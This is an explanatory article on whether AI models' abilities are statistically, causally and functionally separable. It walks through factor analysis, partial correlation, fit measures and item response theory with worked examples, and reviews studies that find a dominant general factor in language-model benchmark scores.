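# Whether AI abilities are separable, and how factor analysis and causal discovery test it

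## What would it mean for two AI abilities to be separate?

An AI ability is something that an AI model can do across many tasks, such as planning a sequence of actions, reasoning about cause and effect, or judging whether its own answers are right. Most of the AI models that researchers test for such abilities are large language models, which developers train first to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies, academics and governments often describe these models by listing their abilities, with a level for each. Readers can easily assume from such a list that each ability can change while the others stay the same.

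Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human abilities are separable, mostly using factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations among many tests. Structural equation modelling, a later method, relates those unobserved variables to one another and to outside causes. Researchers use causal discovery to try to infer from data which variables influence which. They now apply all three methods to AI models. But "separate" has at least three meanings here, and two abilities can be separate in one sense and closely linked in another.

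### A score is not an ability

Researchers observe abilities only indirectly, through scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the field mostly reports scores as if they were abilities, so a high score on a mathematics benchmark is reported as mathematical reasoning ability. But a score can easily misrepresent the ability. An AI model may have seen the test questions during training and memorised the answers, the answer key may contain mistakes, and a trivial change, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift the score considerably.

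*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a high jumper to illustrate the difference between a score and an ability. Clearing 85% of attempts is a score, and it means little unless we know how high the bars were. If we know instead that the jumper has the ability to clear two metres, we can predict what will happen with the bar at three.

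One score can also draw on several abilities. The makers of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, intended it to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. To score on it, an AI model has to understand the English, do the sums, and give a final answer that matches the key exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that the makers of 61.2% defined what they were measuring as a composite of parts. It also found that 21.1% require a particular output format, which can add its own difficulty. The paper adds that complicated instructions disproportionately hurt weaker AI models. Scores on two benchmarks with complicated instructions may therefore rise and fall together even if the abilities in their titles are unrelated.

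Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. The term goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Part of the evidence for construct validity is convergent, meaning that the score correlates with other tests of the same thing, and part is discriminant, meaning that it does not correlate with tests of different things. Discriminant validity is a claim about separateness, but benchmark makers seldom make the comparisons needed to check it. Only 35.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the new benchmark even with others aimed at something similar.

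### Predicting one ability from another

Two abilities are statistically separate if, across AI models, knowing the level of one does not help to predict the level of the other. The usual gauge is the correlation coefficient, r. Plot each AI model as a point, with one score along the bottom and the other up the side. If the points lie on a rising straight line, r is 1; if they lie on a falling one, r is −1; if there is no straight-line trend, r is 0. (A curved relationship can hide behind an r of 0, so zero correlation is a slightly weaker condition than separateness.)

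Here is an invented example with eight AI models. Four had little training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), and four had a lot. Both rows list the models in the same order.

| | Four small AI models | Four large AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Translation score | 30, 30, 40, 40 | 70, 70, 80, 80 |
| Arithmetic score | 30, 40, 30, 40 | 70, 80, 70, 80 |

Across all eight AI models, the correlation between translation and arithmetic scores is 0.94, so anyone who knows a model's translation score can guess its arithmetic score to within about five points. Among the small models, however, the translation score doesn't help, because those that score 30 in translation have arithmetic scores of 30 and 40, and so do those that score 40. The same is true among the large models, so compute produces the whole correlation.

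Partial correlation is the tool for seeing this. It is the correlation that remains between two variables after a third has predicted as much of each as it can. The recipe is to predict both scores from compute, keep the errors, and correlate the errors. Compute predicts 35 for every small AI model and 75 for every large one, so the errors are all plus or minus five, and they do not correlate. There is also a shortcut. With T for translation, A for arithmetic and C for compute, the partial correlation is

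(r(T,A) − r(T,C) · r(A,C)) / √((1 − r(T,C)²) · (1 − r(A,C)²))

Each score correlates at 0.97 with compute, and 0.97 squared is 0.94, so the top line comes to zero.

Whether two abilities are statistically separate therefore depends on which AI models are in the sample and what the analyst holds constant. The abilities will appear far more dependent on a leaderboard that mixes very small and very large models than in a comparison of only the latest flagship models, even if none of the models has changed.

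Real correlations can be as high as the invented one. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, grades 28 AI models on ten dimensions. Even "holding ambiguity", one of the two dimensions the paper identifies as least redundant, correlates at 0.96 with a composite of the other nine. The ten dimensions seem to measure one quality, but the correlation might also come from the grading. A single AI judge supplied the grades behind that figure, and a judge that favours a model overall could raise its scores on every dimension.

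### Changing one ability without the other

Suppose a developer takes one of the small AI models above and trains it only on arithmetic problems. Its arithmetic score rises from 30 to 60, and its translation score stays at 30. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the original model only on translation, and its translation score rises while its arithmetic score stays at 30. The two abilities are causally separate, because training can change either one without changing the other. Their correlation of 0.94 across AI models is not evidence against this.

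The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two mental processes as distinct modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can be changed without changing the other. Showing this takes two manipulations, one that affects process A but not B, and another that affects B but not A. One manipulation isn't enough. For example, a developer might improve an AI model's summaries without changing its reading, but damage to its reading would ruin the summaries too, so it would be odd to call the two abilities separate.

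As with benchmarks, an experimenter sees only measures, not the processes behind them. Sternberg distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one process, from composite measures, which reflect several. To interpret a composite measure, the experimenter also needs a rule for how the processes' contributions combine, and usually has to test that rule together with the other hypotheses. Scores on word problems are composite measures, so if extra arithmetic training raises them, the gain may come from better arithmetic or from practice at reading the questions.

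*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, observes that the argument runs from a hypothesis about modules to the data it predicts, whereas experimenters often want to infer the number of modules from a pattern in the data. It argues that the patterns most useful for testing a hypothesis about modules are not the most useful for inferring how many there are.

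A low correlation also does not establish that two abilities are causally separate. Suppose arithmetic training also improves planning a little, but developers who buy more arithmetic data buy less planning data. The two effects could cancel, leaving the abilities uncorrelated across AI models even though arithmetic training would still improve planning.

### When a task needs both

The last sense concerns what happens when an AI model uses two abilities on the same task. Prunty and colleagues call a task compensatory if strength in one ability can offset weakness in another, and bottlenecked if the weakest required ability sets the limit. Remembering future errands is compensatory, because careful planning can make up for a poor memory. Driving is bottlenecked, because a person who has never learned the movements involved cannot drive, even with superb spatial reasoning.

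Their statistical model covers both cases with one formula. For each ability that a test question calls on, take the margin m, which is the AI model's ability minus the question's demand. Then combine the margins into a single number z:

z = −(1/τ) · log(average of e^(−τm))

When τ is close to zero, z is the plain average of the margins. When τ is very large, z is the smallest of them. A standard S-shaped curve turns z into a probability of success. (The full version adds a constant, here set to zero.)

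Suppose a question requires an AI model to read a French invoice and check the total, and the model's margins are +4 in arithmetic and −2 in French. If the abilities compensate fully, z is the average of the two margins, 1, and the chance of success is 73%. If the weaker ability is a strict bottleneck, z is −2 and the chance is 12%. With τ at 1, it is about 21%. A bottleneck is the more realistic assumption here, because the model can't check an invoice it can't read. Averaging would be fine for an exam with one section on French and another on sums. So whether two abilities are separate in this sense depends on the task as well as the pair. Abilities that are causally separate can still be needed together, since a developer can train French and arithmetic one at a time and the model will still need both for the invoice.

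### What the published lists assume

The best-known recent list of AI abilities is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists based largely on factor analysis of test results. Three involve memory (working memory, storing new long-term memories and retrieving old ones), and two are senses (vision and hearing). The other five are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total AGI Score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

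Hendrycks and colleagues call the ten abilities "distinct axes for measurement" but also "deeply interdependent". For example, advanced mathematics needs on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical ability, and recognising an image takes knowledge as well as vision. They also cite studies that found AI models' capabilities highly correlated with the compute used in pretraining, as in the invented example. Their total score, however, gives ten points of speed the same value as ten points of memory, so a gain in one fully compensates for an equal loss in the other. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same criticism of what he calls a "flat checklist".

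Changing how the scores are averaged can change the result substantially. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recomputes them with a family of averages that penalize unevenness more and more severely. GPT-5's plain average is 58% in this version, but its average over the whole family, from lenient to strict, is 24%. The drop is convincing, but the exact figure is less so, because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. A geometric mean (multiply the ten scores, take the tenth root) is zero if any score is zero. Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth and gets 16%; one ten-thousandth would have given about 25%. He also says that adding the scores implicitly assumes that the abilities are independent as well as compensatory, meaning that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Adding them does assume that they compensate for each other at a fixed rate, but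 it doesn't assume independence, since even two perfectly correlated scores can be averaged.

Google DeepMind's list does not require weighing abilities against each other, because it has no total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition. Each AI model would get a profile showing the share of a human sample it outperforms on each faculty. They say outright that the faculties are not independent but "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another". Yet their protocol calls for tasks that isolate each faculty, which presupposes that such tasks exist. Burnell and colleagues doubt this for learning and memory, though they suggest some failures that would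 belong to only one of the two. For example, an AI model that recalls old facts perfectly well but cannot update them has a learning problem. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so it offers no evidence yet on whether the faculties are separable in real ones.

Both lists take their divisions from research on people, but the divisions differ. Hendrycks and colleagues put planning under on-the-spot reasoning and have no axis for metacognition, an AI model's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Burnell and colleagues make metacognition a faculty, put planning among the executive functions, and split causal understanding between problem solving and memory. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, combines metacognition with critical thinking in one of the nine scales of its AI Capability Indicators. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks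 to Structured Capabilities*, reject the flat list and arrange 14 domains in three layers. They put planning and metacognition in the top layer and treat both as depending on capacities such as memory and reasoning, but say they have not validated those dependencies.

The number of dimensions is also unsettled. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues to two dimensions on theoretical grounds, and leaves vision and hearing out of both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model a single number, similar to a general factor, and finds that this number predicts most benchmark scores well. It also acknowledges that capabilities probably depend on a range of skills.

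These choices matter for forecasting AI's effect on jobs. The OECD maps its nine scales onto the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI could soon affect. Such a forecast would be wrong if it assumed that one ability could improve alone when all nine in fact move together, or that all nine would improve in step when developers can train them one by one.

Whether two abilities appear separate can depend on the test questions. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities and had two AI models rate how much of each capability was needed to answer each of almost 20,000 questions. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters could not agree. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because hard questions tended to demand many capabilities at once, which left their statistical model little basis for telling them apart. They stress that demands that occur together need not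 be conceptually similar. An AI model could have two distinct abilities, but if every question that requires one also requires the other to the same degree, no analysis of its answers could distinguish them.

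## How does factor analysis infer abilities from a table of scores?

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each test. Analysts usually rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because a point on one test doesn't mean the same as a point on another. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives six correlations for four tests and 190 for 20 tests. These make up the correlation matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each test and 1s down the diagonal.

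To explain these correlations, an analyst proposes a number of unobserved abilities, works out what correlations they would produce, and compares the predicted correlations with the observed ones.

### The factor equation

For a single AI model, the equation is

x = Λη + ε

Here x is the list of an AI model's scores on p tests, and η (eta) is the list of its levels on k factors, where k is much smaller than p. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns. The loading in row 3, column 2 is how much the score on test 3 rises when factor 2 rises by one unit. The last term, ε (epsilon), is the part of each score that the factors do not explain, including luck and anything peculiar to that test, such as its output format. The loadings are the same for every AI model, while η and ε differ between models.

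Nobody can observe η or Λ, and one model's scores are far too few to solve for them. But the equation has a consequence for the whole table. Suppose that the leftovers in ε are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. Then the covariance matrix of the scores (for rescaled scores, the same thing as the correlation matrix) must be

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + E

Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. E has each test's leftover variance on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Software searches for the loadings, factor correlations and leftover variances that make Σ as close as possible to the matrix computed from the real scores.

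The zeros in E are a strong assumption. They mean that once we know an AI model's factor levels, a surprisingly good result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on any other. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption fails when tests share an extra source of difficulty, such as the complicated instructions discussed earlier. An analyst who ignores this will get either a bad fit or a supposed ability that is partly skill at following instructions.

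### Four tests and one factor

Suppose four tests all depend on a single ability, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (loading 0.9) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test B (loading 0.8) | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test C (loading 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
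| Test D (loading 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Squaring a test's loading gives its communality, the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor. The communality is 81% for test A and 36% for test D, which leaves 0.19 and 0.64 as their entries in E.

A real analyst has only the correlations and must work backwards. Multiply A's correlations with B and C, then divide by the correlation between B and C: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, and the square root of that is A's loading, 0.9. With three tests this nearly always gives an answer, because there are three correlations and three loadings to find, so getting one is no evidence that a single ability exists. The fourth test makes the hypothesis falsifiable, since four loadings now have to produce six correlations. There are three ways to divide the tests into two pairs, and each gives a product:

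- AB × CD = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- AC × BD = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- AD × BC = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman, who founded factor analysis, used this equality as his test for a single factor. *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927) explains that whenever the equality holds throughout a table of correlations, every score divides into a part due to a general factor, which he called g, and a part specific to that test. Spearman added that this defines g "by site rather than by nature". It is whatever the tests have in common, and one cannot tell from the arithmetic whether that is intelligence or something else.

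Spearman also found cases where the equality fails. Schoolchildren's marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated too strongly, in part because some of the children had been learning Latin for longer. If C and D in the table were the two Latin tests, and the extra years of Latin raised their correlation from 0.42 to 0.60, the first product would be 0.432 while the other two stayed at 0.3024. (In real data the products never match exactly. Spearman describes working out how much of a gap to put down to chance as the greatest trouble in developing the theory.)

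The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone dropped the restriction to one factor. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, argues that Spearman's test is stricter than his hypothesis, because a strong general factor could exist alongside others and the products would then be unequal. Investigators could also pass Spearman's test by discarding whichever mental tests violated it. Several batteries of mental tests could each pass, each with its own g, while a mixture drawn from all of them failed, and there would be no statistical reason to call one of those factors the general one. Thurstone replaces the equality of products with the rank of the correlation matrix, calculated after communalities have replaced the 1s on the diagonal. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be built by combining the others. It equals the smallest number of independent factors that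 will reproduce the correlations, which is 1 in Spearman's case.

### Factors are not principal components

Some studies of AI models use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across AI models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The analyst computes a component from the scores, whereas *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* describes a factor as a latent variable thought to explain why the scores correlate.

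Kearns shows that PCA amounts to the factor equation with ε set to zero, so it counts the variation peculiar to each test as ability. In the four-test example, PCA gives loadings of 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73 in place of the true 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The overestimate is largest for the test with the lowest true loading. The first component accounts for 67% of the total variance, although the ability accounts for only 57.5%.

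The difference matters more when there are several abilities. *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis* found that components inflate loadings most when each ability has few tests, and that they understate the correlations between abilities. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.6 and each has three tests with loadings of 0.7. Two components, each summarizing one ability's tests, will correlate at only about 0.45 because noise in the tests weakens the correlation. PCA can therefore make abilities look more separate than they are.

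### Choosing the number of factors

Even a table of random numbers has some nonzero correlations, so it will appear to contain a few weak factors. *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) introduced parallel analysis, the usual way to allow for this. The method uses each component's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance the component accounts for. Each test contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues in the four-test example add up to 4. The largest is 2.69.

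The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. The largest real eigenvalue is compared with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on. The analyst keeps factors until a real eigenvalue fails to beat its random counterparts. For example, *Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* analysed ten questionnaire items answered by 778 people:

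| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real eigenvalue | 5.139 | 1.179 | 0.872 |
| 95th percentile of random eigenvalues | 1.229 | 1.163 | 1.116 |

The result is two factors, though the second only just qualifies.

*The comparison data forest* notes that simulation studies usually rank parallel analysis among the most accurate methods. The number of factors it keeps can still depend on the threshold, since some analysts compare real eigenvalues with the random average rather than the 95th percentile. In *Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge*, which concerns a questionnaire about cultural competence, the fifth real eigenvalue is 2.220, above the random average of 2.209 but below the 95th percentile of 2.274. Using the 95th percentile keeps four factors, while using the average would keep six.

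The simulation can underestimate the noise in data from public AI leaderboards, which may lead the analyst to keep too many factors. The random tables have independent rows, but many of the models on these leaderboards are slightly altered copies of one another, so a table with 4,000 rows may contain far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

### Rival structures

In an exploratory factor analysis, the software estimates every loading, and the analyst names the factors based on the result. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst sets some loadings to zero in advance, for example by letting the arithmetic factor affect only the arithmetic tests. These zeros fix what each factor means. Exploratory analysis cannot do this by itself, because an analyst can rotate its factors into other sets that fit equally well. The zeros also turn a theory about abilities into a testable prediction about correlations.

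Suppose two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.64 with each other, and so do two planning tests. Each of the following structures can produce these correlations, but they differ in how arithmetic is related to planning.

| Structure | Assumption | Correlation between an arithmetic test and a planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Arithmetic and planning are uncorrelated abilities | 0 |
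| One general factor | All four tests measure the same ability | 0.64 |
| Correlated factors | Arithmetic and planning are two abilities that correlate, here at 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Higher-order factor | A general ability influences arithmetic and planning, which in turn influence the tests | 0.32 |
| Bifactor | A general factor enters every test directly, and uncorrelated arithmetic and planning factors account for what else each pair shares | 0.32 |

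(The tests load at 0.8 on their own ability, or on the general factor if there is no other. In the higher-order case both abilities load at 0.71 on the general one, and in the bifactor case every loading is 0.57.)

Hardy and colleagues test all five structures on AI models, along with a looser bifactor model whose specific factors are allowed to correlate with one another. They describe independent factors as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, which treat each benchmark as a measure of a separate ability. The independent-factor structure is the easiest to refute, because a single solid correlation between benchmarks is enough.

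A correlation of 0.32 rules out both independent factors and a single general factor, but it leaves three structures with quite different implications. If the higher-order structure is right, general ability can improve a planning test only by improving planning. In a bifactor model it acts on the test directly, and the planning factor is only what the planning tests share beyond that. An AI model could have a low score on this factor and still plan better than most, because its general factor is high. The factors in a bifactor model are also uncorrelated because the analyst required them to be. It would be a mistake to fit one and then report that planning had turned out to be independent of general ability. (With more tests the three structures can begin to imply different correlations, though not in every case.)

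### Adding model size

A structural equation model combines the factor equation with others, of which the simplest is

η = Γz + ζ

where z is a list of outside variables, Γ (capital gamma) holds the slopes that connect them to the factors, and ζ (zeta) is the part of each ability that they do not predict. In their analyses of AI models, both Kearns and Hardy and colleagues include the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is the usual measure of its size.

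Factor analysis gives a fairer picture of how abilities grow. Suppose an ability rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in model size. Scores will then rise by 0.9 units on a test with a loading of 0.9, and by 0.6 units on a test with a loading of 0.6. Someone looking only at the raw scores might conclude that two skills were growing at different rates, when both tests measure the same ability and the second measures it less well. Hardy and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope of the raw scores is the slope of the ability multiplied by the loading.

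The same equations also give partial correlations between abilities rather than between scores. If the arithmetic and planning factors correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.8 with log size, then size accounts for 0.64 of the 0.8. The partial correlation controlling for size is (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44. An advantage of using factors instead of raw scores is that the factor equation has already separated out the noise in each test.

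An arrow in a diagram of these models does not necessarily represent a cause. Kearns calls model size an "upstream cause" of capabilities when he motivates his statistical model, but he warns that it does not allow causal inference. Larger AI models might do better because their developers also gave them more or better training data, and the diagram would still have the same arrow from size.

### What the fit measures reward

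Analysts compare structures by measuring how far the correlations each one implies are from the real ones. The basic measure is χ² (chi-squared), which grows with the discrepancy and with the number of AI models, N. They judge χ² against the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities estimated to reproduce them. Four tests have six correlations, and the one-factor model estimates four quantities, so df = 6 − 4 = 2. If the factor model is right, χ² should be about equal to df, so most measures of fit use the amount by which χ² exceeds df.

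The comparative fit index (CFI) is

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where the zeros mark a baseline model in which no test correlates with any other. A CFI of 0.95 means that the structure has removed 95% of the baseline's excess misfit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df · (N − 1)))

which spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom. Between two structures with the same excess misfit, it favours the one with fewer free quantities. By convention, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 count as excellent. Hardy and colleagues caution that statisticians calibrated such cutoffs on samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 variables. With around 4,000 AI models, RMSEA can react to discrepancies too small to matter.

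The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) start instead from the likelihood L, which is how probable the observed data are under the best-fitting version of the statistical model:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln L

BIC = d ln N − 2 ln L

Lower values are better, and d is the number of estimated quantities. In a sample of 4,000 AI models, each additional quantity adds a penalty of 2 points to AIC and 8.3 to BIC, so BIC tends to select simpler structures than AIC.

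These measures can disagree. When Kearns added model size to a five-factor model of 19 tasks, CFI worsened from 0.984 to 0.978 and RMSEA from 0.062 to 0.068, but AIC and BIC both improved by more than 3,000 points. CFI and RMSEA probably worsened because the larger statistical model must also reproduce every task's correlation with size, which it does imperfectly, whereas AIC and BIC improved because knowing a model's size makes its scores much easier to predict. Kearns prefers the version with size because it is more parsimonious. That is reasonable for prediction, but the gain in AIC does not show that the five factors are the right ones.

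Another check is to predict answers that played no part in the fitting. Hardy and colleagues report this as AUC, the chance that the statistical model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as likelier to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three of their structures, fitted to six benchmarks, had these median results:

| Structure | CFI | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
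| Independent factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers little better than guessing, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The independent-factors structure predicts almost as well as the best predictor, even though it clearly misrepresents the correlations between benchmarks. How well a structure predicts single answers is therefore weak evidence about whether abilities are separate.

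Hardy and colleagues also randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted every structure. The flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit alone does not show that the benchmarks' names correspond to real abilities.

### Abilities that add and abilities that multiply

Item response theory works with single answers rather than total scores. In its simplest form, an AI model with ability θ (theta) answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

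P = σ(θ − b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. A fuller version lets questions differ in how sharply they distinguish strong models from weak ones. It also adds a minimum chance of guessing correctly, such as 25% on a question with four options. Kearns adapts this version to whole tasks.

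This approach is closely related to factor analysis. For right-or-wrong data, factor analysts assume that each answer has a hidden continuous score and is correct if that score passes a threshold. Hardy and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent for such data.

With more than one ability, the analyst has to decide how they combine. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compare two rules. In the compensatory one, abilities add:

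P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

where d is the question's difficulty. In the noncompensatory one, the question has a difficulty for each ability, and the probabilities multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose one AI model has abilities of 1 and 1, another has abilities of 3 and −1, and a question's difficulties are all zero.

| | Abilities add | Probabilities multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model (1 and 1) | 88% | 53% |
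| Lopsided model (3 and −1) | 88% | 26% |

The two models are indistinguishable if abilities add. But if probabilities multiply, the lopsided model's weaker ability limits its chance of success to 27%, however strong the other ability becomes. This resembles the strict bottleneck that Prunty and colleagues describe, in which only the weakest ability counts, but multiplying gives the balanced model a lower chance than the 73% it would have under that bottleneck.

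In the additive formula, only the sum of the abilities affects the answer, so a model with two abilities makes the same predictions as a model with one ability equal to their sum. Whatever the AI models' abilities are like, this guarantees the result Huang and colleagues found, that their two-dimensional compensatory model barely improved on the one-dimensional one. The result therefore doesn't support their inference that the two abilities are not interchangeable. For a fair comparison, each question needs its own weights, as in σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d), so that some questions depend more on one ability and some on the other. The bifactor model that Hardy and colleagues fit has such weights.

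Ordinary factor analysis is compensatory too, since Λη is a weighted sum. Thurstone stated this assumption openly and thought the problem was "well-nigh hopeless" without it. The assumption can hide an ability completely. Suppose every question in a test requires both reading and arithmetic, and the AI models in the sample almost never make arithmetic mistakes. Their scores will then vary only with their reading ability. Factor analysis will give arithmetic a loading close to zero, even though no model could pass the test without it.

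## Do AI models' scores reflect one general ability or several?

Since 2023, researchers running factor analyses on large language models have variously reported one, two, three and eight factors. They mostly agree that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another. The researchers disagree about what remains in the scores after accounting for a general factor.

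### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed the scores of 29 AI models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. However, 29 models is a very small sample for estimating the 351 correlations between pairs of tasks. In a sample of that size, a true correlation of 0.5 can easily come out anywhere between 0.16 and 0.73.

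Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 AI models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll classification of mental abilities: on-the-spot reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. In people, tests of different mental abilities correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

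They had planned to fit a higher-order structure, with a general ability influencing the four narrower ones, but the fit failed. Each narrower ability should have some variance that the general one does not explain, and for two of the four the software estimated that variance as negative, which is impossible. This may be because the scores showed hardly any sign that knowledge and reading were separate abilities. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, and at 0.94 to 0.96 with the two history tests that were supposed to measure reading.

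Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a specific one. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. Loadings on it ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, while loadings on the specific factor averaged 0.50.

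Ilić and Gignac's final structure fits well (CFI = 0.984), but they arrived at it by seeing how other structures failed on the same data, so the good fit is not an independent test. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, which probably raised the correlations between tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their battery is narrower than a full human intelligence test, so they call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence.

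### One dominant factor in newer benchmarks

The general factor has persisted as benchmarks have become harder and more varied. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 AI models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

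Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that the ten benchmarks were missing something, so they adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and is penalized for reopening boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker works out a sorting rule from feedback and must notice when it changes. Across ten AI models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks.

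The results for the individual tests are less consistent. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Among the six AI models with scores on both, it correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The other two tests correlated only weakly to moderately (0.43 and 0.24) with benchmarks chosen to draw on the same abilities, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

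Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that their tests measure distinct abilities beyond the general factor. That may be right, but ten AI models are too few to establish it. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.68. AI models also did worse with images than with text on all three tests, so the image version of Raven's may measure vision rather than abstract reasoning.

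Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It then calculated rank correlations, which depend only on how two benchmarks rank the AI models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were statistically separate abilities, the median across categories would be close to zero. However, some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five AI models in common, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will correlate more strongly.

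In Epoch AI's separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half the variance. All its main weights are positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of the benchmarks. The second component only just passes parallel analysis. It has positive weights on tests of agents, which carry out long tasks such as office work or operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five AI models with the highest scores on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

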